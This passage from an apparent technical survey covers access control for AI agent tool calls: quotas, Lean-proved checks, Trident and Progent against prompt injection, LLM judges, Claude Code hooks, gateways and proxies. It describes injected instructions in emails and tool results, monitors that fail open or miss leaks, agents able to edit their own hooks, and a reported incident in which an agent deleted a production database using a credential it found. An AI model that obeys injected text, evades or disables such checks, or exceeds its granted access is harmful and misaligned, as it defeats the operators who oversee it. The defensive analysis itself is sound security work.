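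A layer with reservations also needs a rule for refunds that fail. If the payment service stops responding, the shop may not know whether the customer got the money. *Agenra* deducts from the quota before it runs the tool and doesn't restore the amount if the tool fails. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime that releases a reservation if it can establish that the action never started. Otherwise, the runtime assumes the maximum was used unless it has a better measurement. Both approaches prevent overspending, but under Agenra's rule, repeated failures could use up the whole allowance without any customer being refunded.

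### What a proof about the decision covers

Editing a policy that has quotas can have unintended effects, the problem *Agenra* was built to study. Suppose a policy's first permission lets an agent delete file B once, and its second lets the agent delete file A once. The agent can delete A and then B. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, because the system applies the first one that fits. The remaining permission doesn't cover B, so a job that used to work now fails. The agent can also delete A twice, which nobody intended.

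Agenra detects such changes with checks proved correct in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. On 51 policy edits written for the study, the checks approved all 21 that kept existing jobs working and none of the 30 that broke one. An approved edit can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two keeps every existing job working but also allows a second copy to go out.

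The core that makes live decisions also has Lean proofs, which depend on several assumptions. The core handles one call at a time, which rules out the simultaneous-refund error but makes calls wait for each other. The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates the policy, passes calls to the core and runs the tools, and they assume that tools do exactly what their descriptions declare. In one test, a batch tool was registered with fewer effects than it had, and the proved core allowed an undeclared deletion.

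### What the decision cannot settle

A policy can lack a necessary rule without anyone noticing. In *Agenra's* main example, an agent sends a colleague a cleaned-up version of a private report. The original policy required the text to be classified as public, but not that it came from the cleaning step. In a replay of calls that agents had proposed in earlier trials, this policy allowed five that would have sent some other public text instead of the report. A new rule about the text's origin blocked all five and still allowed the six legitimate ways of doing the job. But an agent could still run an attacker's text through the cleaning step and send the result. A further rule closed this gap, but writing it required knowing exactly what the task was supposed to achieve.

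An allowed action can also serve the wrong purpose. If a customer falsely reports a broken lamp, the request for €90 passes the rules on identity, amount and daily total, just as an honest one would. Fatmi states that Faramesh does not guarantee that the agent's intentions are correct. The shop could require a photograph or a return receipt, but the layer would then be checking evidence, which can be forged, rather than the purpose of the request.

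A third difficulty is that a value doesn't reveal its source. The bank account number in a refund request may have come from the shop's customer file or from a stranger's email, and it will be well formed in both cases. The policy can distinguish them only if the software around the model has tracked where each value came from. Agenra does this by attaching labels to stored values. When a tool combines several values, the result gets the strictest confidentiality level among them and counts as untrusted if any of them was. Zhou and Zhang note more generally that a document can supply facts for a decision without having any authority to approve it. For example, an email may be a good source for the fact that a lamp is broken but a very poor one for the account that should receive the refund.

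### Fixing the rules before untrusted text arrives

Many useful jobs can't be fully specified in advance. *Trident* (2026) uses the example of an employee who tells an agent to deal with a caterer's email, pay the invoice and let a manager know. The agent has to read the email to find out what to do, but an attacker may have planted a false account number in it. If the system writes its rules after reading the email, the attacker can influence the rules.

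Trident divides the work among three language models. The first writes the rules for the task before any model opens the email, and sees only the user's request, the list of tools and the company's permanent policy. The second reads the email but can't call tools. The third plans the task without seeing the email's text, using short answers and sealed references to the rest. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks every output of all three.

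For the caterer, the rules allow at most one payment, of up to $5,000, to an account from a vendor record on file. The payment template leaves the account number blank. The planner then runs a query to identify which of the company's three approved vendors sent the invoice, and the checking program fills in that vendor's account number from the company's records. An account number from the email can't fill the blank because the program has labelled it untrusted. The amount comes from the email, since no company record contains it, so the $5,000 cap is the only protection against an inflated invoice.

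Trident also limits how far the email can steer the plan. It measures each answer the planner receives in bits. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among three vendors counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58. If the planner may receive at most β bits of answers and σ bits of feedback about whether its actions succeeded, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible behaviour. The proof is sound, but the number grows quickly. In Trident's tests on tasks of this kind, the median run used at least 19 bits of answers and 5 of feedback, and 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences. Trident reports that the budgets never took effect in its main runs and attributes the results to the sealed text, the rules and the user's approvals.

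Trident prevented most attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks when there was no attack. With GPT-4.1 and no defence, attacks succeeded in 68.1% of runs. With Trident, they succeeded in 4.1% if the user approved every request, and in none if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Results with real users will fall somewhere in between. Under attack, the agent completed 54.2% of tasks with Trident and 20.2% without it. When there was no attack, it completed 60.7% with Trident and about 86% without it. The tests used older models because the newest ones resist these attacks, so the size of the benefit for a current model is unclear.

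The comparison with Progent, a defence in which a model revises the rules after reading tool results, is the most direct evidence on the timing of the rules. When the user approved every revision, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.8% for Trident. The two systems differ in other ways, but an attacker who can get the rules widened has an obvious advantage. Setting the rules early helped little when the user told the agent to do whatever an email said. If the user approved everything, attacks on those tasks succeeded in 13.9% to 27.8% of runs, because the attacker's instruction looked just like the ones the user wanted carried out.

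### Written rules or a model as judge

Since written rules have gaps, a developer might prefer to have a second language model judge whether each action is acceptable. The second model can recognize a dangerous command that no rule covers, but it can also make mistakes that are hard to predict. An attacker who controls the text of the action can try to manipulate the second model as well as the agent.

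*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared a set of 174 text-pattern rules with four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a good check should have blocked. Overall, the rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and two of the judges missed 10.5% each. But the rules missed 52.9% in a set of actions involving cloud services and software deployment, which they had not been written for. They missed about 6% in the other two sets, which had been used to improve the rules.

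Combining rules with a judge worked better than combining judges. The rules and one of the judges missed only 1.3% of the dangerous actions in common, about as many as if their mistakes were unrelated. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have had 1.1% in common if their mistakes were unrelated, but they had 5.2%. Judges tend to fail on the same actions, possibly because some actions are hard for any model, and pairing judges from different companies did not clearly help. No attacker in the study adapted to the defences, so the miss rates would probably be higher under deliberate attack.

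Judges are also unstable. According to the operator's records, the same version of Claude Sonnet raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one round of tests and on 76 in another, for which Yang had changed the instructions. In a different round, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a version of Claude Opus that Yang had not requested. If f contains a model, d can change while A, P and S stay the same, so an auditor who repeats an old decision may get a different answer.

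*ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a deterministic rule can still be wrong, in which case it gives the same wrong answer every time. The paper reports encouraging results from having a language model evaluate a written policy using a fixed set of facts about each tool, but it still recommends keeping the policy explicit so that people can test it.

For refunds, the limits of €100 and €500 should be written rules, because checking them takes only arithmetic and an error costs money. A model could then read the conversation behind each refund that passes these rules and look for signs of fraud. It should be able to turn a permit into a refusal or a delay, but never a refusal into a permit, so that its mistakes inconvenience customers without breaking the limits. If the layer stores the model's verdict as part of S, the final decision is again a fixed function of its inputs, and the auditor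 can repeat it without rerunning the model.

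## Checks inside the agent's own software

The earliest place to check a tool call is the harness, which still has the whole conversation that led to the call. Developers put four kinds of checks there.

A tool wrapper is a function that runs in place of the tool and calls the real one only if the arguments pass a check. A wrapper around `issue_refund` could compare the amount with the €100 limit and return an error message to the model instead of paying. Wrappers are easy to write, but the rule is part of the agent's code, so only a developer can change it. A tool added later has no check until someone wraps it too.

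Permission rules are lists that the harness applies to every call. Claude Code checks its lists of calls to deny, to ask about and to allow, in that order, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic documents how the rules treat chained commands and linked files. If one line chains several commands, each needs permission, and a single denied command blocks the whole line. If a file name is a link to another file, an allow rule applies only when both the link and its target match, but a deny rule applies when either does. When a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code usually saves a new allow rule for later sessions.

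A pre-call hook is a program that the harness runs before each tool call and that can block the call. It can check conditions that a list of patterns can't express, such as whether a code freeze is on. A policy engine evaluates a set of rules at the dispatch step, when the harness is about to hand the call to a tool. It can use the history of the run, for example to block an email because of a file the agent read ten steps earlier.

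| Check | What it receives | What it can return | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrapper | The arguments of one tool | The tool's result or an error | The agent's developers |
| Permission rules | The tool's name and arguments | Allow, ask or deny | Users, project teams and organizations, through settings files |
| Pre-call hook | The name and arguments, plus details of the session | Allow, ask, deny or defer, and rewritten arguments | The same people, and the authors of plugins they install |
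| Policy engine at dispatch | The call, the user's request and the run so far | Proceed, stop, ask a person or substitute another action | Whoever maintains the policy |

### A hook that blocks deletions

Anthropic's reference for Claude Code hooks explains an example script that blocks `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. The configuration specifies the event that triggers the hook (`PreToolUse`), the tool it applies to (`Bash`, the command line), a filter for commands that start with `rm`, and the script's location.

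Suppose Claude proposes to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`. Claude Code pauses the call and sends the script a record of it. Shortened, the record looks like this:

```json
{
  "cwd": "/home/ana/shop",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": {"command": "rm -rf /tmp/build"},
  "tool_use_id": "call-17"
}
```

The first field is the folder the agent is working in, and the last identifies this call. If a subagent (a helper the main agent started) proposed the command, the record also identifies the subagent. For a tool on an MCP server, the record includes the server's name and where the server's definition came from. Anthropic advises operators to base trust on the definition's origin, not the server's name.

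The script extracts the command, finds `rm -rf` in it and prints an answer:

```json
{"hookSpecificOutput": {
  "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
  "permissionDecision": "deny",
  "permissionDecisionReason": "A person must approve this"
}}
```

If a hook script answers "deny", Claude Code blocks the call and passes the reason to the model, which can try something else. The answer "ask" shows the user a permission prompt, and "allow" skips the prompt. "Defer" pauses a run that has no user at the keyboard, so that another program can collect an answer and resume the run later. If several hooks disagree, the order of precedence is deny, defer, ask, allow. A hook with no objection can finish without printing anything, and the permission rules then decide. An "allow" from a hook doesn't override a deny or ask rule, according to Anthropic's permissions guide for developers.

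By default, this kind of hook fails open. If the script is missing, crashes, prints malformed output or exceeds its time limit, the call still goes ahead. An exit code of 2 blocks the call, but an exit code of 1, which Unix programs conventionally use to report failure, does not. A mistyped file path can therefore disable the check, and the only sign is an error notice in the transcript. The *Hooks Reference* for Command Code, another coding agent, describes the same behaviour for unexpected exit codes and malformed output. Failing open makes more sense for hooks that do other jobs, such as tidying up code or sending notifications, because a broken script shouldn't stop the work.

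Since version 2.1.295 of Claude Code, an operator can add `"onFailure": "block"` to a hook that runs a script or calls a web address. If the hook fails, Claude Code then blocks the tool call. Anthropic suggests testing this by leaving the script out and asking Claude to list the files in a folder. The request should fail. An operator who relies on a hook for security needs both the setting and the test.

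The hook's settings need protection too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads them from four files, and an organization can add its own managed settings. Users can switch off their own hooks and the project's, but not the organization's. According to Anthropic's guide, users can also ask Claude to add, change or remove hooks, which lets the agent edit the check that governs it. Claude Code treats the project's settings folder as a protected path, but one of its modes skips permission prompts, including those for protected paths.

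### The same rule in an instruction file

A developer could instead write "never run `rm -rf`" in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code adds to the model's context. This takes one line, and the model may also apply it to ways of deleting a folder that the script's author didn't think of. But Anthropic states that such instructions influence what Claude tries to do and don't change what Claude Code allows.

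In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how effective written rules were when another text contradicted them. They asked five models from DeepSeek and Anthropic to draft the context for a product offer as a tool call. The prompt included an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, none of which belonged in the call. Most versions of the prompt also included a memo claiming that the tool required these details.

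With no visible privacy rule, the models put at least one of the four details into the call in 20 of 30 sessions. A general instruction to minimize data reduced this to 18, and an explicit ban on the four fields reduced it to 14. The strictest rule tied the ban to this purpose and destination and stated that it took precedence over any memo, but there were still 8 leaks in 30 sessions. Both DeepSeek models stopped leaking under this rule, while each of the three Claude models leaked at least once. Each model had only six sessions at each level, all with the same task, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. They show that a rule that works with one model may fail with another, which is a problem for an operator who changes models every few months.

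The models' explanations were a poor guide to the leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without using any of the exception or override language that Dong and colleagues searched for. A monitor looking for that language would have missed all 26, but the four details were plainly visible in the arguments.

### AgentSpec

Two systems from 2025 showed what a policy engine in this position could look like. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and an action to enforce. A rule for the shop might read:

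```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger issue_refund
check !is_original_payer
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before any refund, the engine checks whether the money is going to someone other than the original payer (the exclamation mark means "not"). If so, it refers the decision to a person. The check uses `is_original_payer`, an ordinary function that someone has to write, and the rule is only as reliable as that function. A rule can also stop the run, substitute a prepared action, or send the problem back to the model for a new plan. If no rule applies, the action proceeds.

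Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on an agent that runs Python code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent refused or ignored many of them but proposed a program in 422 cases. By the paper's per-category counts, the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which fits the counts if one excludes two categories where the agent's code did not contain the requested fault (333 of 364, or 91%). The researchers then inspected the flagged programs themselves and let 58 through as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

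The rules also stopped a household robot agent from completing any dangerous task in ten categories, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios tested. People had written the rules for the kinds of danger that appeared in the tests, so these results provide little evidence about dangers that nobody foresaw.

Having a model write the rules saved work, but some of the rules were too narrow or too broad. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules using a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some rules protected only the sensitive files mentioned in the examples. A rule for the robot banned all pouring, including watering a plant. The checks added little delay, since testing a rule's conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose average run lasted 25 seconds.

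### Progent and its revision

A policy in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments, such as allowing a chat message only if the recipient is `alice`. The engine tries the forbid rules first and then the allow rules. It follows the principle of fail-safe defaults by blocking any call that matches neither, whereas AgentSpec allows such calls. A blocked call can end the run, go to the user, or return an instruction to the model to try another way.

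Since nobody can write a separate policy for every request, a language model writes one from the user's request and may revise it as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's own chat account, so the agent needs three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the policy can limit chat messages to that account. But one of the recent messages contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this order misleads the model that writes the policy, the next revision will allow sending email.

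Progent's current version has a check for this. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. The system applies a revised policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P didn't. To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would block. If there is none, the revision takes effect. If there is one, the revision needs approval. The permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, whatever the policy-writing model has read. In the example, the limit on chat messages would pass automatically, but the permission to send email would not.

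This check addresses a criticism of Progent as first described. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result could lead the update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver prevents this from happening unnoticed, but it can't distinguish a legitimate expansion of the policy from a malicious one, so whoever approves the expansion has to make that judgement.

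On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent remained about as useful on both. These runs used OpenAI's GPT-4o and approved every policy expansion automatically, so the reduction did not depend on human review. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy was never revised. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, which should help with approval fatigue.

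The 1.0% figure doesn't hold in every setting. Progent did worse in Trident's tests, which focused on tasks that need additional permissions partway through and used attacks that were more effective to begin with.

Both systems mostly examine the current call's tool and arguments. Zhou and Zhang describe later systems that examine more of the run. ToolFence checks where sensitive argument values came from, and VIGIL checks the order of events and how values pass between calls. SEAgent looks for suspicious patterns in a graph of the agent's interactions. All three work only if the monitor observed the earlier steps.

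### Checking what each argument contains

Dong and colleagues also built a monitor for the leaks they measured. It addresses a gap in ordinary permissions, which determine whether an agent may use a tool but not which facts it may put into the call. A customer's occupation might be acceptable in a support request but forbidden in a marketing one, even if the same agent makes both.

The monitor bases its decision on the piece of data, its source, the purpose of the task, the destination, and the field of the call that contains the data. The purpose comes from the active task and the destination from the tool's registration, so nothing the model writes in the call can change either. The monitor first rejects unknown tools and fields that the tool's registration doesn't allow. It then searches every remaining value for protected data, planted marker values, and results of known conversions.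 For example, if an income of $175,000 puts a customer in the "premium" tier, the monitor treats "premium" as information about income and can block it in a marketing call.

Depending on the policy, the monitor can block the call, ask for confirmation, convert or remove a value, or let the call through. If several of these apply, it applies the strictest. A confirmation covers only the exact call the user saw, much as Faramesh binds a permit to one action. The monitor stores a SHA-256 hash of the complete call alongside the approved fields, so the approval is void if the agent changes the recipient after the user clicks "yes".

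The monitor's effect has been measured only in a very limited way. Dong and colleagues replayed calls based on 12 of their synthetic sessions through the monitor, and it blocked all 12 calls that copied forbidden profile data. In a second set, where some calls were allowed to include an occupation, it blocked all nine forbidden calls and let all three permitted ones through. These results confirm that the code follows its rules, but they don't show how many leaks it would stop in a working agent, because no model was running and every protected value had a complete and correct label. The monitor would also miss a paraphrase, such as "in her forties" for an age of 43, unless someone had registered that conversion in advance.

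### What a check in the harness cannot guarantee

A check in the harness has the most information about what a call is for. Progent starts from the user's request, and Dong and colleagues' monitor starts from the purpose of the task. But the check is also easier to disable or circumvent because it runs inside the agent's own software.

A check inside the agent's own software may run in the same process as the code it governs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems, which run their checks at a level that ordinary programs can't alter. The paper examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, and all four controlled file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over that code could also tamper with the check. An extension can also replace the program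 behind a trusted tool's name, so that the check approves the name but different code runs.

Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled, but Claude Code has a version of the same problem. Its hook scripts run as separate processes, but the harness still controls whether they start and how their results are used. A plugin can also include a "mod", whose code runs inside Claude Code's process. Anthropic states that a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refused or a hook blocked if the machine has neither managed settings nor a business login. With either one, those refusals stand by default. By Anderson's standard, everyone who writes a mod installed on a machine with neither is part of the security apparatus.

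The check also covers only the call the model requests. If the agent asks to run a script, the harness receives the command that starts it, but not a list of the files the script will open or the addresses it will contact. Claude Code's rules for reading and editing files cover its own file tools and the common file commands it recognizes, but not a program that opens files by itself. Anthropic says a rule on command text is not a security boundary around a program, and recommends a sandbox when a restriction must hold. Data can also reach the model without a call. When a user mentions a file in a prompt, Claude Code normally inserts the contents directly, and no pre-call hook runs.

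Finally, every framework needs its own integration. AgentSpec intercepts one internal function of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. To support Microsoft's AutoGen, it would have to attach to a different function. Shi and colleagues wrote an add-on for LangChain and a separate wrapper for OpenAI's agent toolkit. A company that uses several agents has to repeat this work for each one, and again when a framework changes.

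Even products from the same company can handle a hook's timeout differently. In Claude Code, a hook script that times out lets the call through by default, but in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a hook written as a function inside the developer's program blocks the call when it times out. Hooks can also miss calls when tool names differ. On Windows, Claude Code may run shell commands through a tool called `PowerShell`, and a hook written only for `Bash` doesn't run for those commands.

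## Gateways and network proxies between the agent and its tools

A company that runs several agents can check their tool calls in one place by putting a gateway between the agents and the tool servers. A gateway is a proxy that inspects each call and either forwards or refuses it. It works with any harness that calls tools through MCP, and a plugin inside the agent can't switch it off because it runs as a separate process. But the agent sends it only a tool name, some arguments and usually a token that identifies the caller, while the conversation that would explain the call stays in the harness.

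### A refund through a gateway

Suppose the shop's support agent reaches its refund tool through a gateway. The agent connects to the gateway as if it were the tool server, and the gateway makes its own connection to the real server. Before July 2026, each of these connections carried a continuing MCP session. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes the July version of the protocol as stateless. Each request now stands alone but still crosses both connections.

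The agent first asks which tools are available. The gateway collects the list from the tool servers, removes the tools this caller may not use and returns the rest. Learn Cloud Native (2026) describes one product, agentgateway, that repeats the check on every call, so a caller can't use a hidden tool by calling it directly.

Later the agent requests a €90 refund. The gateway verifies the token's signature and expiry, parses the call and evaluates the policy. The caller's role comes from the token, which the model can't alter, but the model wrote the order number and the amount. The gateway can therefore reliably enforce a €100 limit, but that doesn't establish whether €90 is the right amount for this order. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction for a bulk discount, where the customer's tier comes from the token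 and the quantity from the model.

If the policy allows the refund, the gateway forwards the request under its own identity, so the agent never needs the refund server's key. The reply comes back through the gateway, which can search it for hidden instructions or confidential data before passing it on. The refund has already gone through by then, so inspecting the reply can protect the agent's next decision but can't reverse the refund.

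### Three gateways and their defaults

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that sits between an MCP client and its tool servers. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, checks each call against written rules and inspects the results. A rule can allow a call, deny it or require approval. The toolkit evaluates calls one at a time and doesn't yet look for harmful sequences, so an agent with permission to read customer records and to send email could do both in turn. The toolkit was in public preview in April 2026.

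agentgateway (2026), also open source, reached version 1.0 in March. It joined a Linux Foundation programme in June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* (2026). It applies deny rules first, then requirements that every request must meet, then allow rules. With no rules at all, every call goes through. With only deny rules, any call that matches none of them goes through. Adding a single allow rule reverses this default, and the gateway then refuses every call that no allow rule covers.

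Agentgateway's *Authorization* advises against deny rules because missing information can silently disable them. Suppose a rule denies callers whose group is not `eng`. If a caller's token contains no group, the comparison fails, the rule doesn't apply and the call may go ahead. A rule that requires the group to be `eng` refuses the same caller.

agentgateway's *MCP authorization* lists what its tool rules can use: the tool's name, the server it belongs to and the details in the caller's token. They can't use the arguments. A €100 limit therefore needs a separate rule at the level of the network route, which, according to agentgateway, can read them.

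An operator can also have an outside service make the decision. agentgateway's *External authorization* gives this service two seconds to answer by default. Over HTTP, the gateway forwards only the header with the caller's credential unless configured to send more, so a service meant to check refund amounts would not receive the amount. Over gRPC, the gateway can reuse stored decisions. The maintainers warn that it may then apply one request's decision to a different request if the lookup key omits a relevant property. Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to remembered checks also applies to these stored decisions.

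AWS offers a gateway in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The gateway's policy service became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The service blocks every call by default, and administrators permit particular calls with rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. It also blocks any call that matches a `forbid` rule, even if other rules permit that call.

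Software can analyse Cedar rules for mistakes, such as a rule that can never allow anything, but it can't check a rule against an intention that nobody has formalized. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is that only John may process refunds, and only refunds of $500 or less. The example rule tests for an amount below 500, so it would refuse John's refund of exactly $500. Analysing the rule's logic alone wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the rule is consistent.

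AgentCore can only allow or deny an action, but its rules can make an action depend on an earlier approval. One rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a share sale only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour. Rules can also keep a running total for up to 24 hours. But each total covers a single session, so a new session starts from zero, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. The service also records an action's result only when the action has finished, so a total based on results would omit refunds still in progress. The shop's €500 daily limit would still need a shared ledger with reservations.

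| System | Decisions | If no rule matches | If it can't get a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Allow, deny, require approval | Microsoft's announcement gives no default | Microsoft's announcement gives no default |
| agentgateway | Allow, deny | Allows the call, unless an allow rule exists | Denies if an HTTP decision service returns anything but a success code |
| AgentCore Policy | Allow, deny | Denies | Denies if the gateway lacks permission to evaluate the policy |

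agentgateway can also pass requests to an external server that modifies them. According to agentgateway, it blocks requests by default when that server is unavailable, but an operator can choose to fail open.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that an administrator can put either one AgentCore rule or the whole policy engine into an observe mode like Oathpost's. If the whole engine is in this mode, even a rule marked ACTIVE blocks nothing. Someone who audits only the list of rules could easily conclude that they are in force.

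### An outbound web proxy

An agent that can run commands can reach the outside world without MCP. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database with a web request from the command line, which an MCP gateway would not have received. An outbound web proxy handles requests from any program on the machine that sends its web traffic through the proxy.

If PocketOS had used one, the command would have had to go through the proxy to reach Railway's API. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy could have read the name of the destination but not the request. PocketOS ran its business on Railway, so that name would presumably have been on any list of approved destinations.

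To learn more, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate, which the operator has configured the machine to trust, reads the request, and encrypts it again for the real destination. It would then have found a request to delete a volume and the volume's identifier. Unlike an MCP gateway, it would have had no tool name or schema to explain these fields, so someone would have had to write a rule for Railway's format. Nothing in the request showed that the agent's task was limited to staging.

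Products distinguish between these levels of inspection. Google's Agent Gateway has one type of policy that relies on request headers and another that inspects the contents more deeply, according to Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions*. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* explains that administrators write conditions on the host and path for destinations their company hasn't registered. agentgateway can consult a decision service once per connection, before reading any request. A refusal blocks the whole connection, while an approval covers every request on it unless a second check examines each one.

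The sample rules in Precinct's *OPA*, from a small gateway project, refuse every destination except three companies that provide AI models. This is a sensible default, but it checks only the host, not the account. If an agent sent customer records to an approved company using a stranger's account, the destination would still match. To detect this, the proxy would have to read the credential and know which accounts belong to the operator.

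### Making the route compulsory

A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes an August 2026 design in which the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy. The proxy proves its identity through mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends present a certificate. If the shop's agent tried to contact the refund server directly, the server would refuse the connection whatever the request contained.

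The proxy takes its rules from a mandate, a document signed by the person or organization granting authority. The mandate lists the permitted tools, limits on their arguments, a validity period and, optionally, quotas. Each grant specifies whether a matching call may proceed or needs confirmation. The proxy permits or escalates matching calls accordingly and denies all others, including calls under a mandate that has expired or whose signature it can't verify. It also denies calls if its list of revoked mandates is too old.

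An agent may pass part of its authority to another agent if the mandate allows this. For a new mandate with scope Σ′, validity period V′ and conditions Γ′, the proxy requires

Σ′ ⊆ Σ, V′ ⊆ V and Γ′ ⊇ Γ

where the symbols without a prime belong to the original mandate. The second agent can have fewer permissions, a shorter period and more conditions, but never the reverse. A call that needed confirmation under the original mandate still needs it.

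Racioppi presents Mandato as a system under construction, with measurements planned but no results yet. Racioppi also claims that tool servers need no modification, which seems to conflict with the requirement that they reject every caller except the proxy. A company can configure its own servers that way, but it usually can't do so for an outside payment service that accepts any caller with a valid key. The nearest substitute is to give only the gateway the key, but this fails if the agent finds a copy in a file, as PocketOS's agent did.

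AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* describes a similar restriction for programs hosted on AgentCore, which can include MCP servers. One rule allows calls from the gateway's role (the identity under which it operates), and a second explicitly denies everyone else, overriding any broader permission elsewhere in the account. AWS warns that the restriction depends on controlling who can assume the role, because anyone who does can call the program as if they were the gateway.

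These restrictions protect the tool servers, but the agent could still send the shop's customer list to an unrelated website. To prevent this, the operator has to use a firewall that the agent can't change to block all outbound traffic except connections to the gateway, the outbound proxy and, if the harness calls a hosted model, the model's provider. The block has to cover every protocol, including the lookups that turn host names into addresses, because those also carry data off the machine.

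The server-side restriction is still needed when outbound traffic is blocked, because the firewall limits only the machines behind it. A copy of the agent on a developer's laptop could still call a refund server that accepts anyone with a key.

The default is easier to maintain for a support agent that uses five tools than for a coding agent that downloads software from many places. Users complain when a destination is missing but not when an entry is too broad, so the list tends to become more permissive unless someone reviews it.

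### Credentials, identity and outages

A gateway holds the tool credentials so that its agents don't need them. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* describes a gateway role that can evaluate policies, call the tools behind the gateway and read the secrets used to log in to them. *Simplified and Secure MCP Gateways for Enterprise AI Integration* (2025) lists managing keys and tokens among the difficulties of running a gateway. An attacker who takes over the gateway gets access to every tool behind it. Leaving keys scattered across developers' files is also risky, and a company can watch one gateway more closely than a hundred laptops. A gateway may not be worthwhile for an operator with a single agent and two harmless tools.

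A gateway can hide the user's identity from the tool behind it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who requested a task, the program that chose the action, the software holding the credential and the service receiving the request may all be separate. If every refund arrives under the gateway's identity, a payment service can no longer apply a different limit to each clerk.

Token exchange can restore part of this. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes trading the user's token for a narrower one that identifies both the user and the agent. AWS lists token exchange as available for MCP servers but not for Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs), which accept only the gateway's role. Even a token that identifies both the user and the agent doesn't include what the user asked for. Mandato copies a declared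 purpose into each log record, but that purpose comes from the mandate, so it describes the job the agent was authorized to do, not the particular request behind a call.

A gateway can also stop every agent at once. CNOE's *Feature Specification* (2026) describes such a failure in a platform that used agentgateway. On fresh installations, the chat agent reported every tool server as unavailable, although the servers were healthy and the user had permission. The agent contacted all the servers together at startup, and each contact triggered its own authorization check. The checks queued, taking 75 to 150 milliseconds or more each, and the slower ones exceeded a limit of 200 milliseconds. The gateway was configured to fail closed, so it refused those requests, and the agent treated each timeout as a permanent fault.

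The proposed repair raises the limit to ten seconds and makes the agent retry temporary failures a limited number of times. It keeps the gateway fail-closed and still treats a genuine refusal as a refusal.

### Seven gateways compared

Microsoft reports that its toolkit evaluates typical rules in under a millisecond, but how a gateway presents tools to the model can also affect how long a whole task takes. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven widely used gateways. AgentCore, agentgateway and two others give the model the full list of tools at the start. Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost instead give it a few functions for finding tools when it needs them.

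The main experiment used 150 ordinary tasks and 300 attacks in customer management, finance and travel. For each task, Zheng and colleagues added up to 1,500 real but unrelated tool descriptions. The averages below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the stronger of the two models tested.

| Measure | Extra tools | Full list | Search when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 0 | 87.2% | 85.1% |
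| Ordinary tasks completed | 1,500 | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Time per task | 0 | 20.8 s | 30.1 s |
| Time per task | 1,500 | 64.1 s | 38.7 s |
| Tokens per turn | 0 | 8,300 | 9,100 |
| Tokens per turn | 1,500 | 233,300 | 12,600 |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 0 | 47.2% | 30.9% |

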